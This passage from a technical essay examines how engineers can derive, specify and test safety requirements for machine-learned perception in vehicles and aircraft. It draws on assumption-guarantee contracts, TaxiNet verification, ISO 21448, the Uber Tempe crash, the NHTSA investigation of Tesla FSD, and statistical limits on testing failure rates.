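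Engineers can write the result as a contract that specifies what a component may assume about its environment and what it guarantees if that assumption holds.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Westman and Nyberg (2013), in *A Reference Example on the Specification of Safety Requirements using ISO 26262*, used contracts to break down a safety goal for the fuel gauge in Scania trucks. While the parking brake is off, the gauge must show less fuel than the tank holds, or drop below zero to signal an error. The item is a control unit that estimates the fuel volume from the position of a float in the tank and from the engine's consumption. It can meet the goal only under certain assumptions, and somebody or something else is responsible for each of them:

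- The driver does not refuel while the parking brake is off.
- The float's position is within 10% of the actual fuel volume.
- The engine's control unit reports consumption to within 1%, or sends an error code, or its message is more than 0.3 seconds late.
- The instrument cluster displays the value it receives.

Inside the control unit, the software that estimates the volume relies on the assumption that its input either matches the float's position or carries an error flag. Meeting that condition is the safety requirement for the component that reads the sensor, which in turn relies on an assumption about a voltage. Westman and Nyberg traced this chain of assumptions and requirements down to individual functions in the truck's C code.

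Westman and Nyberg (2017), in *Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems*, set out the mathematics. A behaviour is a history of the values that quantities such as speed and distance take over time. Let M be the set of behaviours that a component allows, A the set that fits the assumption, and G the set that fits the guarantee. The component satisfies the contract (A, G) if

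A ∩ M ⊆ G,

meaning that every behaviour that the component allows and that fits the assumption also fits the guarantee. If the environment's behaviours all lie within A, the guarantee holds for the two together. A supplier can therefore check the component while the carmaker checks the environment, and the contract is almost all they need to share.

The definition has a loophole. If a detector works only with 30 images per second and the vehicle delivers 15, the two have no behaviour in common, so the guarantee holds trivially even though the combination doesn't work. Westman and Nyberg close the loophole with further conditions on both sides, which ensure that at least one joint behaviour exists.

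Contracts compose if each component's assumptions follow, without circular reasoning, from other components' guarantees or the vehicle's own assumptions, and if the guarantees together imply the safety goal. Engineers can then check each component separately and conclude that the whole system meets that goal.

### Braking for a stationary obstacle

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Half a second passes between the camera image and the start of braking, and the car then slows down at 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

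15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres.

The planner commands full braking once the estimated distance to the obstacle is 35 metres or less, and keeps braking until the car stops. Perception may overestimate the distance by at most 8.75 metres. With that error, braking starts when the obstacle is actually 26.25 metres away, and the car just stops in time.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
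|---|---|---|
| Perception | The obstacle is stationary, and the weather and light are within the operational design domain | The estimate exceeds the true distance by at most 8.75 m |
| Planner | It receives an estimate for every image | It orders full braking at an estimate of 35 m or less, and does not release the brakes |
| Brakes | The road is dry | The car slows down at 6 m/s² or more, starting no later than 0.5 s after the image |

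If the speed never exceeds 15 m/s and the obstacle comes into view early enough, the three guarantees together imply that the car stops before reaching the obstacle. An obstacle that perception misses never triggers the brakes, so for this contract a miss counts as an unlimited overestimate.

Underestimates matter too, because they cause ghost braking. Suppose a second safety goal forbids braking for an obstacle 60 metres away or more. Moving the planner's threshold then changes both limits on perception:

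| Planner brakes at an estimate of | Largest overestimate | Underestimate must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | none is small enough | 35 m |
| 30 m | 3.75 m | 30 m |
| 35 m | 8.75 m | 25 m |
| 40 m | 13.75 m | 20 m |

With a threshold of 25 metres, even perfect perception would trigger the brakes too late. Above that, each metre added to the threshold allows one more metre of overestimation and one less of underestimation. The vehicle determines the sum of these two tolerances, 33.75 metres, and the planner's designers decide how to divide it.

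A limit of 8.75 metres at every distance is stricter than the car needs. If perception estimates that an obstacle is 90 metres away when it is 70 metres away, the error is harmless as long as the estimate falls to 35 metres by the time the true distance is 26.25 metres. A long run of misses is also harmless if it ends before that point. A requirement on the whole sequence of estimates can allow such errors, like a stop-sign requirement stated per approach.

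### The weakest assumption that keeps an aircraft on the taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, automated the search for the most lenient requirement of this kind. Their example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

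The method leaves the camera and the network out and analyses only the controller and the aircraft's motion:

1. The analysts divide the taxiway into three bands (left, centre and right) and the heading into three ranges, which gives nine possible estimates. They model which command the controller gives for each estimate (go straight, turn left or turn right) and how each command moves the aircraft.
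2. They check that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. This uncovers design errors that have nothing to do with perception.
3. They then let the network output any of the nine estimates at any time, however wrong, and a program finds every way in which the aircraft can leave the taxiway or turn too far.
4. Working backwards from these failures, the program removes every sequence of estimates that leads to one.

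The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption. Within the model, a network keeps the aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption, so the requirement excludes no safe network.

If the aircraft is in the right-hand band and heading more than about 12 degrees to the right, only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates, so the network can safely misreport the band as centre or the heading as straight, but not both at once. When the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, any of the nine estimates is tolerable for one step. An ordinary accuracy requirement would count all these errors equally.

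The resulting assumption stays small enough for people to study. A version that refers only to the network's estimates has seven states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 303 possible estimates instead of nine, this version has 301 states and the model has 92,709. A laptop computed the larger assumption in 82 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues also report that their industry partner used the specifications to help work out requirements for the network.

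### Perception contracts built from data

The weakest assumption does not depend on any particular network. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues built contracts from both the outputs of trained networks and the needs of the vehicle.

A perception contract assigns a set of outputs to each true state of the vehicle, instead of a single correct output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it by two conditions. The set must include every output the network produces in that state, at least over a chosen range of environments, and the vehicle must stay within a safe region whichever output in the set it receives. In the braking example, the set for a true distance of 26.25 metres could contain every estimate up to 35 metres. If the network sometimes outputs 38 metres at that distance, no set meets both conditions,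 and the team has to improve the network, narrow the range of environments or change the planner.

Astorga and colleagues tested an algorithm that constructs such sets on a lane-tracking system for an electric vehicle and on a farm robot that follows crop rows. They report that the contracts also generalised well to images recorded while the systems were running. This is encouraging, but following a lane or a crop row is much simpler than recognising every kind of obstacle on a road.

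Later work uses contracts to find the conditions in which a given network is good enough. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) analysed an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its algorithm narrows the contract and the range of conditions step by step, and can identify conditions that may be unsafe, such as a low sun. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji et al., 2025) strengthened the second condition. Its contracts also ensure that the vehicle converges on its target, using a Lyapunov function, a measure of the distance from the target that has to keep shrinking.

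*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) studied the taxiing aircraft again and found that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. A contract that covers both conditions has to allow for the worse performance, and may then be too weak to prove the aircraft safe.

In the concept phase, engineers can compute a weakest assumption before anyone has trained a network, as long as they have a model of the controller. A perception contract, however, needs a trained network for its first condition, so only its second condition is available at that stage.

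### From a safety target to a tolerable miss rate

All these contracts forbid unsafe outputs entirely, and no camera network is likely to be that reliable. Pai instead allowed the aircraft sign detector a miss rate of up to 10%. This limit is based on a target of 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations, which is the detector's share of the roughly one failure per 1,000 flight hours that aviation guidance allows when the effects are minor.

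Giving a trained component such a target departs from normal practice. ISO 26262 and aviation standards both control software through the rigour of its development and set failure probabilities only for hardware. Pai puts the detector's insufficient performance into the fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, and gives it a probability. Pai argues that even a network that always gives the same output for the same image has a long-run failure rate, because the images it receives occur with certain frequencies.

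The tolerable miss rate depends heavily on how many of the 12 images must contain a detection, which, like the braking threshold, is a design choice made outside the network. If misses are independent, the tolerable rate is about 17% when five detections are required, 12% for six, the number Pai chose, and 8% for seven.

The earlier analysis of the same system used a less precise formula and arrived at five detections and a miss rate of 19%. Under Pai's formula, those values give about 4 failures in 10,000, twice the allowance. The two teams derived different requirements from the same speed, braking and reaction time. Pai's figures leave out false detections because the example assumes that nothing in view resembles a no-entry sign. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

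### Immature models of the vehicle

All these derivations depend on facts about the vehicle that may not be settled in the concept phase. *ATRIUM* notes that a new vehicle project typically lasts about three years, that operating scenarios and functional requirements change during that time, and that some failure modes depend on an implementation that does not exist yet. In the braking example, if the car brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 6, the tolerable overestimate falls from 8.75 to 5 metres. At 4 m/s² the car needs 35.6 metres to stop, so a 35-metre threshold would be unsafe even with a perfect detector.

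A supporter can reply that the contract at least shows what depends on what, so anyone can recalculate the limit in a minute once the new braking figure is known. The team can also allow for uncertainty from the start by setting the limit at 5 metres, so that the requirement holds for any deceleration of at least 5 m/s².

This reply is convincing for brakes, whose plausible range engineers know from earlier vehicles, but less so for the planner. The taxiing controller has three commands and its rules fit into about ten lines, so Păsăreanu and colleagues could model it exactly. A planner for city traffic is far more complicated, and if it is a trained network, nobody can write down its rules in advance. Engineers can then require the planner to follow a simple rule, such as "brake at 35 metres", and derive the perception contract from that rule. But they will have to show later that the planner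 follows it, which may be as hard as checking perception.

### A true distance that the car cannot observe

The perception contract in the braking example refers to the true distance, but the car has only perception's estimate of it.

Safety requirements often have this form. In the fuel gauge example, the truck also measures only the position of a float, not the actual fuel volume. Westman and Nyberg argue that a safety requirement has to refer to the world outside the component, because ISO 26262 defines hazards by what people can observe at the level of the vehicle. A requirement that mentioned only pixels and output numbers could not express that the car must avoid an obstacle. Developers can check the contract before the car goes on sale because they know the true distance on a test track or in a simulator.

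The comparison with the fuel gauge is imperfect because no comparable physical law limits how far a network's distance estimate can be from the truth. The truck cannot observe fuel volume directly, but an assumption about the float relates that volume to something the truck can measure, and the tank's geometry supports the assumption.

Researchers have proposed two ways around the problem for use while the vehicle is moving. In one, Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a version of their assumption that refers only to the network's estimates, so that a runtime monitor can check it. Because this version uses less information, it has to be more restrictive. Using error rates measured on 11,108 images, they calculated that the probability of a violation approaches 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. A violation does not mean that the aircraft is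 about to leave the taxiway, so many of these alarms would be unnecessary.

The other way is to run the contract backwards, from what perception reports to what may be true. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns a map from each perceived value to its possible error, which the controller can allow for. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* similarly works back from an observation to the states that could have produced it. If perception never overestimates distance by more than 8.75 metres, a reading of 40 metres means the obstacle is at least 31.25 metres away, and the planner can act on the lower figure. This is sound only while the contract holds. On a foggy evening unlike anything in the data, the car would still calculate 31.25 metres, but that bound would be unjustified.

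### Whether a network meets its contract

A derived contract states what the vehicle needs, and a real network may fall well short of it. TaxiNet is an example. Păsăreanu and colleagues published error rates for the network, which make it possible to calculate how it does when the aircraft is in the right-hand band and heading further right. If errors in position and heading are independent, as in their model, both estimates are correct only 31% of the time. Because the contract tolerates some errors, 74% of the outputs are acceptable. The derivation has made the requirement much easier to meet, yet about one output in four would still lead the aircraft into an error. (An aircraft that taxis well should rarely be in that position.)

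Supporters can fairly reply that this does not count against the premise, which concerns only whether engineers can derive a requirement. Calculating that a car needs to slow down at 6 m/s² does not make its brakes achieve that rate either, but engineers have established ways to show that a brake meets its requirement. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove formally that the camera and network satisfy the weakest assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can precisely model the sensor and all the outside conditions. They propose using the assumption for testing, training and monitoring instead.

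Pai's example shows how much testing this can take. The margin between the 10% limit and the tolerable 12.4% is small. The test needs at least 26,393 independent images to keep its result within half that margin of the true rate, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The 12 images from one approach are not independent, so the team may need closer to 26,393 approaches than 2,200, in conditions representative of those in which the aircraft will taxi.

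## Failures that the assumptions leave out

The third premise of the argument for "yes" is that the preliminary architectural assumptions cover the ways an element can fail. In the Scania study, the architects asked what would happen if the truck lost an element, or if the element lost power or stopped communicating. These questions suit a control unit, which often fails by ceasing to send messages or by sending an error code. But a trained detector can be wrong even when it has power, a working connection and a confidence score of 0.98.

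### Hazards without a fault

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers the hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out by assuming that a function is safe as long as it works as intended. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025. ISO uses these terms:

- A **functional insufficiency** is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency.
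- An **insufficiency of specification** is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour in certain conditions. For example, a system may be unable to handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included it in the specification.
- A **performance insufficiency** is a technical limitation with the same effect, such as a sensor's limited range.
- A **triggering condition** is the specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off the system's hazardous reaction.

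(The definitions also cover a system's inability to prevent or detect foreseeable misuse.)

In one of ISO's examples, a car on a motorway brakes because its emergency braking system has mistaken a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The performance insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, perhaps the sign's shape together with a low sun.

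A technician who examined this car afterwards would find no departure from the intended state, which is what diagnostic checks are designed to detect. The camera produces a sharp image, the memory contains exactly the parameters that the developers released, and the processor multiplies them correctly. A new control unit would make the same mistake with the same image, because it would run the same network. Every car of this model has had the insufficiency since it left the factory, although most will never pass that sign in that light.

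One could call a learned component's perception mistake a systematic fault, meaning an error that developers built into the design. ISO acknowledges this reading but keeps the countermeasures for functional insufficiencies in a separate standard. The separation makes practical sense because engineers find systematic faults by comparing a design with its specification, and no specification determines which images contain a vehicle.

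Salay and colleagues held that learned components fail as most software does, by producing an incorrect output for some input, although the causes may be specific to machine learning, such as a flawed training set. They concluded that ISO 26262's existing recommendations for failure analysis still apply. Architects could therefore make the third premise hold by adding "wrong output" to their list of failure modes.

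This is worth doing, but the architects learn very little from the new entry. If the truck loses its camera, they know no more images will arrive and can plan for that. "Wrong output" could mean a box that is slightly too wide, a pedestrian missing for one frame, or a pedestrian missing for ten seconds. To choose a countermeasure, the architects need a more specific assumption, for instance that the detector loses pedestrians for at most half a second in heavy rain. The premise therefore holds for the kinds of failure, which engineers can list in advance, but not for the conditions that trigger them, which depend on a network that nobody has trained yet.

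### What the requirement leaves undecided

More careful analysis would uncover some of these conditions. Salay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, give a reason why it can't uncover them all:

1. ISO 26262 presumes that engineers can fully specify what a component should do, and can check each stage of the design against the specification.
2. Nobody can fully specify "pedestrian".
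3. The requirement to identify pedestrians therefore leaves some cases undecided.
4. The training data decide those cases, and any set of training data is incomplete.

If the people who label the images mark children on scooters as cyclists, the detector will learn to do the same. An architect who assumed that the detector reports all children on the pavement as pedestrians would then be wrong, even though everyone had followed the requirement. The labelling team's decision affects safety, but the architect may never hear of it.

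In ordinary software, a detailed design would settle the cases that the assumptions leave out. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, conclude that nobody can fully specify perception or fully verify it.

### Partial specifications

Engineers can still specify properties that every pedestrian has, such as Salay and colleagues' example that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall. Developers can use such a rule during training, or afterwards to discard false detections. SMIRK similarly has rules against physically absurd detections.

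Rules of this type help with ghost braking much more than with missed pedestrians. A height limit can rule out a box as a pedestrian, but it can't identify a pedestrian where the detector has drawn no box. That would take a rule stating which features are enough to make something a pedestrian, and nobody can complete that part of the definition.

### Human performance as the standard

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) makes up for the missing definition by comparing the model with people. If a change to an image does not affect people's judgement, it should not affect the model's output either.

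To find out how much change people tolerate, the researchers recruited about 2,000 participants online. Each participant saw an image for a fifth of a second and decided whether it showed a car. The researchers had altered the images in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. They measured each alteration on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1. For each type, they collected five judgements on each of 1,000 altered images and on the originals, and used a statistical test to find the point where people began to do worse.

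This produced two requirements for each type of alteration. For frost, they are:

- The model's accuracy on images with a visual change of up to 0.84 shall be no lower than on the original images.
- With a visual change of up to 0.91, the model shall keep its original answers as often as it does when the image has barely changed.

The second requirement compares the model only with itself, so testers don't need to know the right answers.

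None of the 13 trained models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came close, such as ResNet50, a well-known image classifier, whose accuracy fell from 99.57% to 99.07% with frost. The test is very strict because it adds a margin for sampling error. In the researchers' worked example with noise, the margin is about one percentage point, so a model whose accuracy did not fall at all would still have failed.

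The method is well suited to the concept phase because its limits come from people. A team could measure them before it has a network, as long as it has images like those the car's camera will take. It can't simply copy the published limits, because the accuracy limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84 on a second set of images with much lower resolution. The experiments also covered only whether an image shows a car, not where the car is.

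A more basic weakness is that the requirements cover only what happens when an image gets worse. A detector that misses every wheelchair user in clear weather would comply as long as it did no worse in frost. Human judgement could settle such cases too, but only if people judged examples of each, which amounts to labelling more data. Hu and colleagues also worked with single images and left out hazards that involve time, so their method cannot detect a system that keeps changing its classification of the same object.

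### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that point. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the driving system had registered:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
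| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It tracked the woman until the impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would walk across the road.

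The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The delay gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over. When it ended, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and it was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

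The wrong classifications were perception errors. They did so much damage because of three assumptions in the design:

- **People cross at crosswalks.** The software did not assign pedestrians elsewhere the goal of crossing the road. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The NTSB also explains that the software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.
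- **A new classification makes old positions irrelevant.** Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when it predicted a path. It then had no record of the woman's movement towards the car's lane.
- **The operator is watching.** The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, and Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

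The assumption about old positions seems the most instructive, because it is harmless as long as classifications rarely change. ISO 21448 calls this kind of weakness a multiple-point functional insufficiency, meaning that it leads to hazardous behaviour only together with an insufficiency in another element. If the software had misclassified the woman as a bicycle throughout, it would still have kept her earlier positions.

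A rough calculation suggests that the car could have stopped in time with a correct path prediction, whatever the classification. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, or 62 metres including the one-second delay.

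Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object. Uber told the NTSB that the revised system would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber's estimate doesn't separate the effect of better perception from that of better design.

A defender of the third premise can fairly object that Tempe shows careless engineering rather than a limit of concept-phase analysis. People often cross roads away from crosswalks, and any competent team could have put this on its list. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of limitations it anticipated. The objection is convincing for the assumption about crosswalks but weaker for the discarded positions. An analyst would have had to foresee that the classification would change repeatedly within a few seconds, which depends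 on how the perception software behaves on a particular object at night.

### Glare, fog and dust

A more recent case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated, so the system can warn the driver. The design's safety therefore depends on the assumption that the system can detect when the cameras' view is poor.

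The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one crash, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) raised the count to nine crashes and moved the investigation to a more advanced stage, called an engineering analysis, which NHTSA estimates covers 3.2 million vehicles.

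In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA attributes the poor performance to the conditions and does not mention a broken part.

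Two functional insufficiencies combined in these crashes. The cameras could not see well enough, and the software meant to detect this did not do so in time. Fixing one triggering condition at a time may be slow. According to Tesla's own analysis, an update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

The case is still open. In its July 2026 *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA referred to an "alleged defect" and asked Tesla which conditions of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise. Architects would need a list of those conditions to make the third premise true. Tesla can use its large fleet on the road to compile one, but a team in the concept phase does not yet have a trained network.

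### Hazards from components rated QM

Some perception components are left off the architects' list of failures because the hazard analysis rated them QM and no safety requirement applies to them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Qualcomm engineers, argues that such a component can still create a serious hazard if it contains AI.

Its case study is a driver-assistance function that allows hands-off driving only on motorways. A perception component determines whether the car is on one. If the car is on a similar road close to a motorway, the component could wrongly place it on the motorway. The car would then offer hands-off driving, and if the driver accepted, it could follow a wrongly calculated path into another vehicle.

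The Qualcomm team analysed this hazard twice. Under ISO 26262, it rated severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2, which gives QM. It noted that the hazard was not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for using the function only where it is allowed. Under ISO 21448, the team used the same severity and controllability ratings, but the first screening does not rate exposure. Both ratings were above zero, so the team had to assess the remaining risk. It assumed, without measurements, that this risk was too high and derived new requirements for the component.

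The example shows that a hazard can pass through one analysis and be caught by the other. It is less convincing as evidence that QM components are dangerous, because changing a single judgement would have changed the QM rating. If the analysts had judged that cars are on such roads more often and chosen E3, the result would have been ASIL A. Choosing C3 would have had the same effect, and C3 is arguable for a driver who has just been prompted to let go of the wheel. A sceptic could conclude that the hazard analysis needed correcting. Even so, a low exposure rating means only that a situation is uncommon, and a function in millions of cars will meet uncommon situations every day.

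The new requirements also show how hard it is to quantify this kind of failure. The component must update its confidence at least five times a second, classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If each update counts as a classification, ten hours contain 180,000 of them, and the 99% limit would allow 1,800 errors instead of one.

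At 100 km/h, the stricter limit of one false classification in ten hours allows one per thousand kilometres. The team's example of an acceptable risk is one undesired event per million kilometres. If every false classification caused the car to wrongly offer hands-off driving, the driver or other parts of the car would have to prevent harm in 999 cases out of 1,000 to meet that level.

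## Whether testing can confirm an assumption about a learned component

Premise 4 of the argument for "yes" is that engineers can confirm their assumptions about perception without knowing how the network reaches its results. For a conventional part, engineers rely on knowledge of the design for much of this confirmation. A brake engineer who has measured a car's deceleration at −20 °C and at 30 °C can also vouch for it at 10 °C, because the physics of brakes makes surprises between those temperatures unlikely. Scania's specialists could likewise settle 25 of the architects' 40 or so questions, mostly because they knew the trucks.

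No comparable theory covers a pedestrian detector. If it finds pedestrians in dry weather at dusk and in rain during the day, nobody can infer that it will find them in rain at dusk. The team has to rely mostly on tests, which it can run only after training. These tests can't confirm the assumption outright, but they can give an upper limit on the failure rate with a stated confidence. That limit applies only to the version of the network tested and to conditions like those of the test.

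### How many trials a failure rate takes

Suppose a detector fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is 5% or less and the detector does get through, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. It therefore needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

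which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |

A test that allows failures needs more trials than one that allows none. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 4,740 trials if it accepts one failure and about 6,290 if it accepts two. It also has to fix the number of failures it will accept in advance, because otherwise it could keep extending the test until the detector passed.

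A detector is likely to pass only if its true failure rate is well below the limit. The chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure is only 22% for a detector whose true failure rate is half the limit, and 74% for one whose rate is a tenth of the limit.

ISO 21448 includes an example that applies the same reasoning to distance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to calculate how far a car with automatic emergency braking has to drive in tests. The system must not brake for no reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, a rate taken from traffic statistics. If drivers caused one such collision per million kilometres (an illustrative value), the car would have to drive about 3 million kilometres without once braking for no reason. The calculation assumes that events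 are independent and that their expected number is proportional to the distance driven.

Bayesian methods let a team combine test results with what it knew before the test. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists a conservative Bayesian method as one way to estimate a vehicle's failure rate, and notes that prior knowledge may help without making the result too optimistic. But the team needs a good reason for its prior belief, and it has no design knowledge of a neural network to base one on.

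The team's choice of which figure to report also matters. In a simplified example in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a sensor that misses none of 1,000 pedestrians has an estimated failure probability of 1 in 1,002. This estimate is an average over the failure rates that remain plausible. The 95% limit for the same data is three times as high, at 3 in 1,000.

### What counts as one trial

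Counting video frames makes a test look much larger than it is, because a detector's misses tend to cluster on particular signs. Suppose a car records 73 usable frames of each of 100 stop signs and the detector makes no mistakes. Treating each frame as a trial gives 7,300 trials and an upper limit of 0.04% on the failure rate, but that limit doesn't apply to signs the car has not yet encountered. For those, each sign should count as one trial, which gives 100 trials and an upper limit of 3%.

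Testing a requirement to confirm the sign in 9,999 of 10,000 approaches therefore takes 29,956 approaches without a failure. If a car passes 200 signs in 1,000 miles, that is about 150,000 miles of driving with no sign repeated. Even then the approaches may not be fully independent, for example if the team recorded most of them in one region during one winter.

Each trial also needs a correct answer to compare with the detector's output. Hoss and colleagues describe tests in which a reference perception system observes the same scene. If both systems miss a pedestrian in the same dark corner, the test doesn't count the miss. A reference that is wrong once in 1,000 encounters is a poor basis for a claim about an error rate of one in 10,000. Simulators supply perfect labels, but Hoss and colleagues consider real-world tests indispensable because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways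 that are hard to simulate.

### Where a miss rate fits in ISO 26262

Part 5 of ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, in which a sound part breaks at an unpredictable moment. For an ASIL D safety goal, such failures should violate the goal less than once in 100 million hours. Engineers estimate the rate from the known failure rates of chips, connectors and other parts. The standard sets no such targets for software and only lists methods for each ASIL.

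A requirement to miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000 fits neither scheme, because the detector can miss someone without any part breaking, and a list of methods doesn't yield a miss rate. The BMW framework attributes the difficulty to ISO 26262's practice of resolving every error that engineers identify. Its example is a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre along the road. However much a team improves its perception system, intensive testing will always find cases that violate this requirement, so the team would never finish resolving errors.

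According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, ISO 26262's parent standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at its highest integrity level, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Applying the hardware target to a detector would not make the assumption practical to confirm by testing. To show with 95% confidence that the detector causes fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, a team would need to run it for 300 million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take a fleet of 1,000 cars, driving day and night, 34 years.

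### The limit that Butler and Finelli described

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

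The figures are more extreme per input. If the system processes ten inputs a second, it is allowed to fail on fewer than three in a million billion. The conversion matters for perception too. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so one harmful frame in 100,000 means about one an hour.

Faster testing can shorten the time required. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. Developers can similarly replay recorded drives through a detector on many computers at once. But they first have to collect the encounters and establish the right answer for each, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer often takes longer than computing it.

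They concluded that engineers must either lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach or give up measuring it, and found neither option appealing. Littlewood similarly holds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can have scientific support. A team can still test a detector against a limit of one miss in 1,000 encounters, which is modest by these standards and takes a few thousand trials to check. The difficulty arises when the vehicle's safety goals require perception to be far more reliable than that.

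### Conditions that a test may not reach

The formula for n also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions the car will encounter on the road. Suppose a detector never recognises a pedestrian through a scratched lens, and one encounter in 10,000 involves such a lens. A random sample of 2,995 encounters has a 74% chance of containing no scratched-lens cases. The detector may still satisfy its requirement despite this fault, because its average failure rate can be below one in 1,000.

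One remedy is to divide the operating conditions into cells and set a requirement for each. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) did this for degraded cameras in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. They started from an existing list of 30 factors, kept those that change the brightness or position of pixels, and gave each a few states, such as "normal", "low" and "high" for scratches on the lens. They then combined the states within five groups and removed impossible combinations.

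| Group | Example | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between units | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | Dirt or scratches | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

Each situation becomes part of a requirement, for example that the detector shall identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away when that combination of defects is present. Shahbeigi and colleagues wrote a position paper, so its results are the grids. They did not test a detector, and they left the question of scale to future work.

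The five grids contain 252 situations. By a rough estimate, ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 in each would take about 755,000 failure-free encounters. A big company could probably manage a programme that large with recorded or synthetic images. But conditions from different groups can occur together, such as a scratched lens at night behind a distorting windscreen. Combining the five groups gives about 81 million situations. Testing each one 59 times, which is enough to rule out only a 5% failure rate, would take nearly 5 billion failure-free trials.

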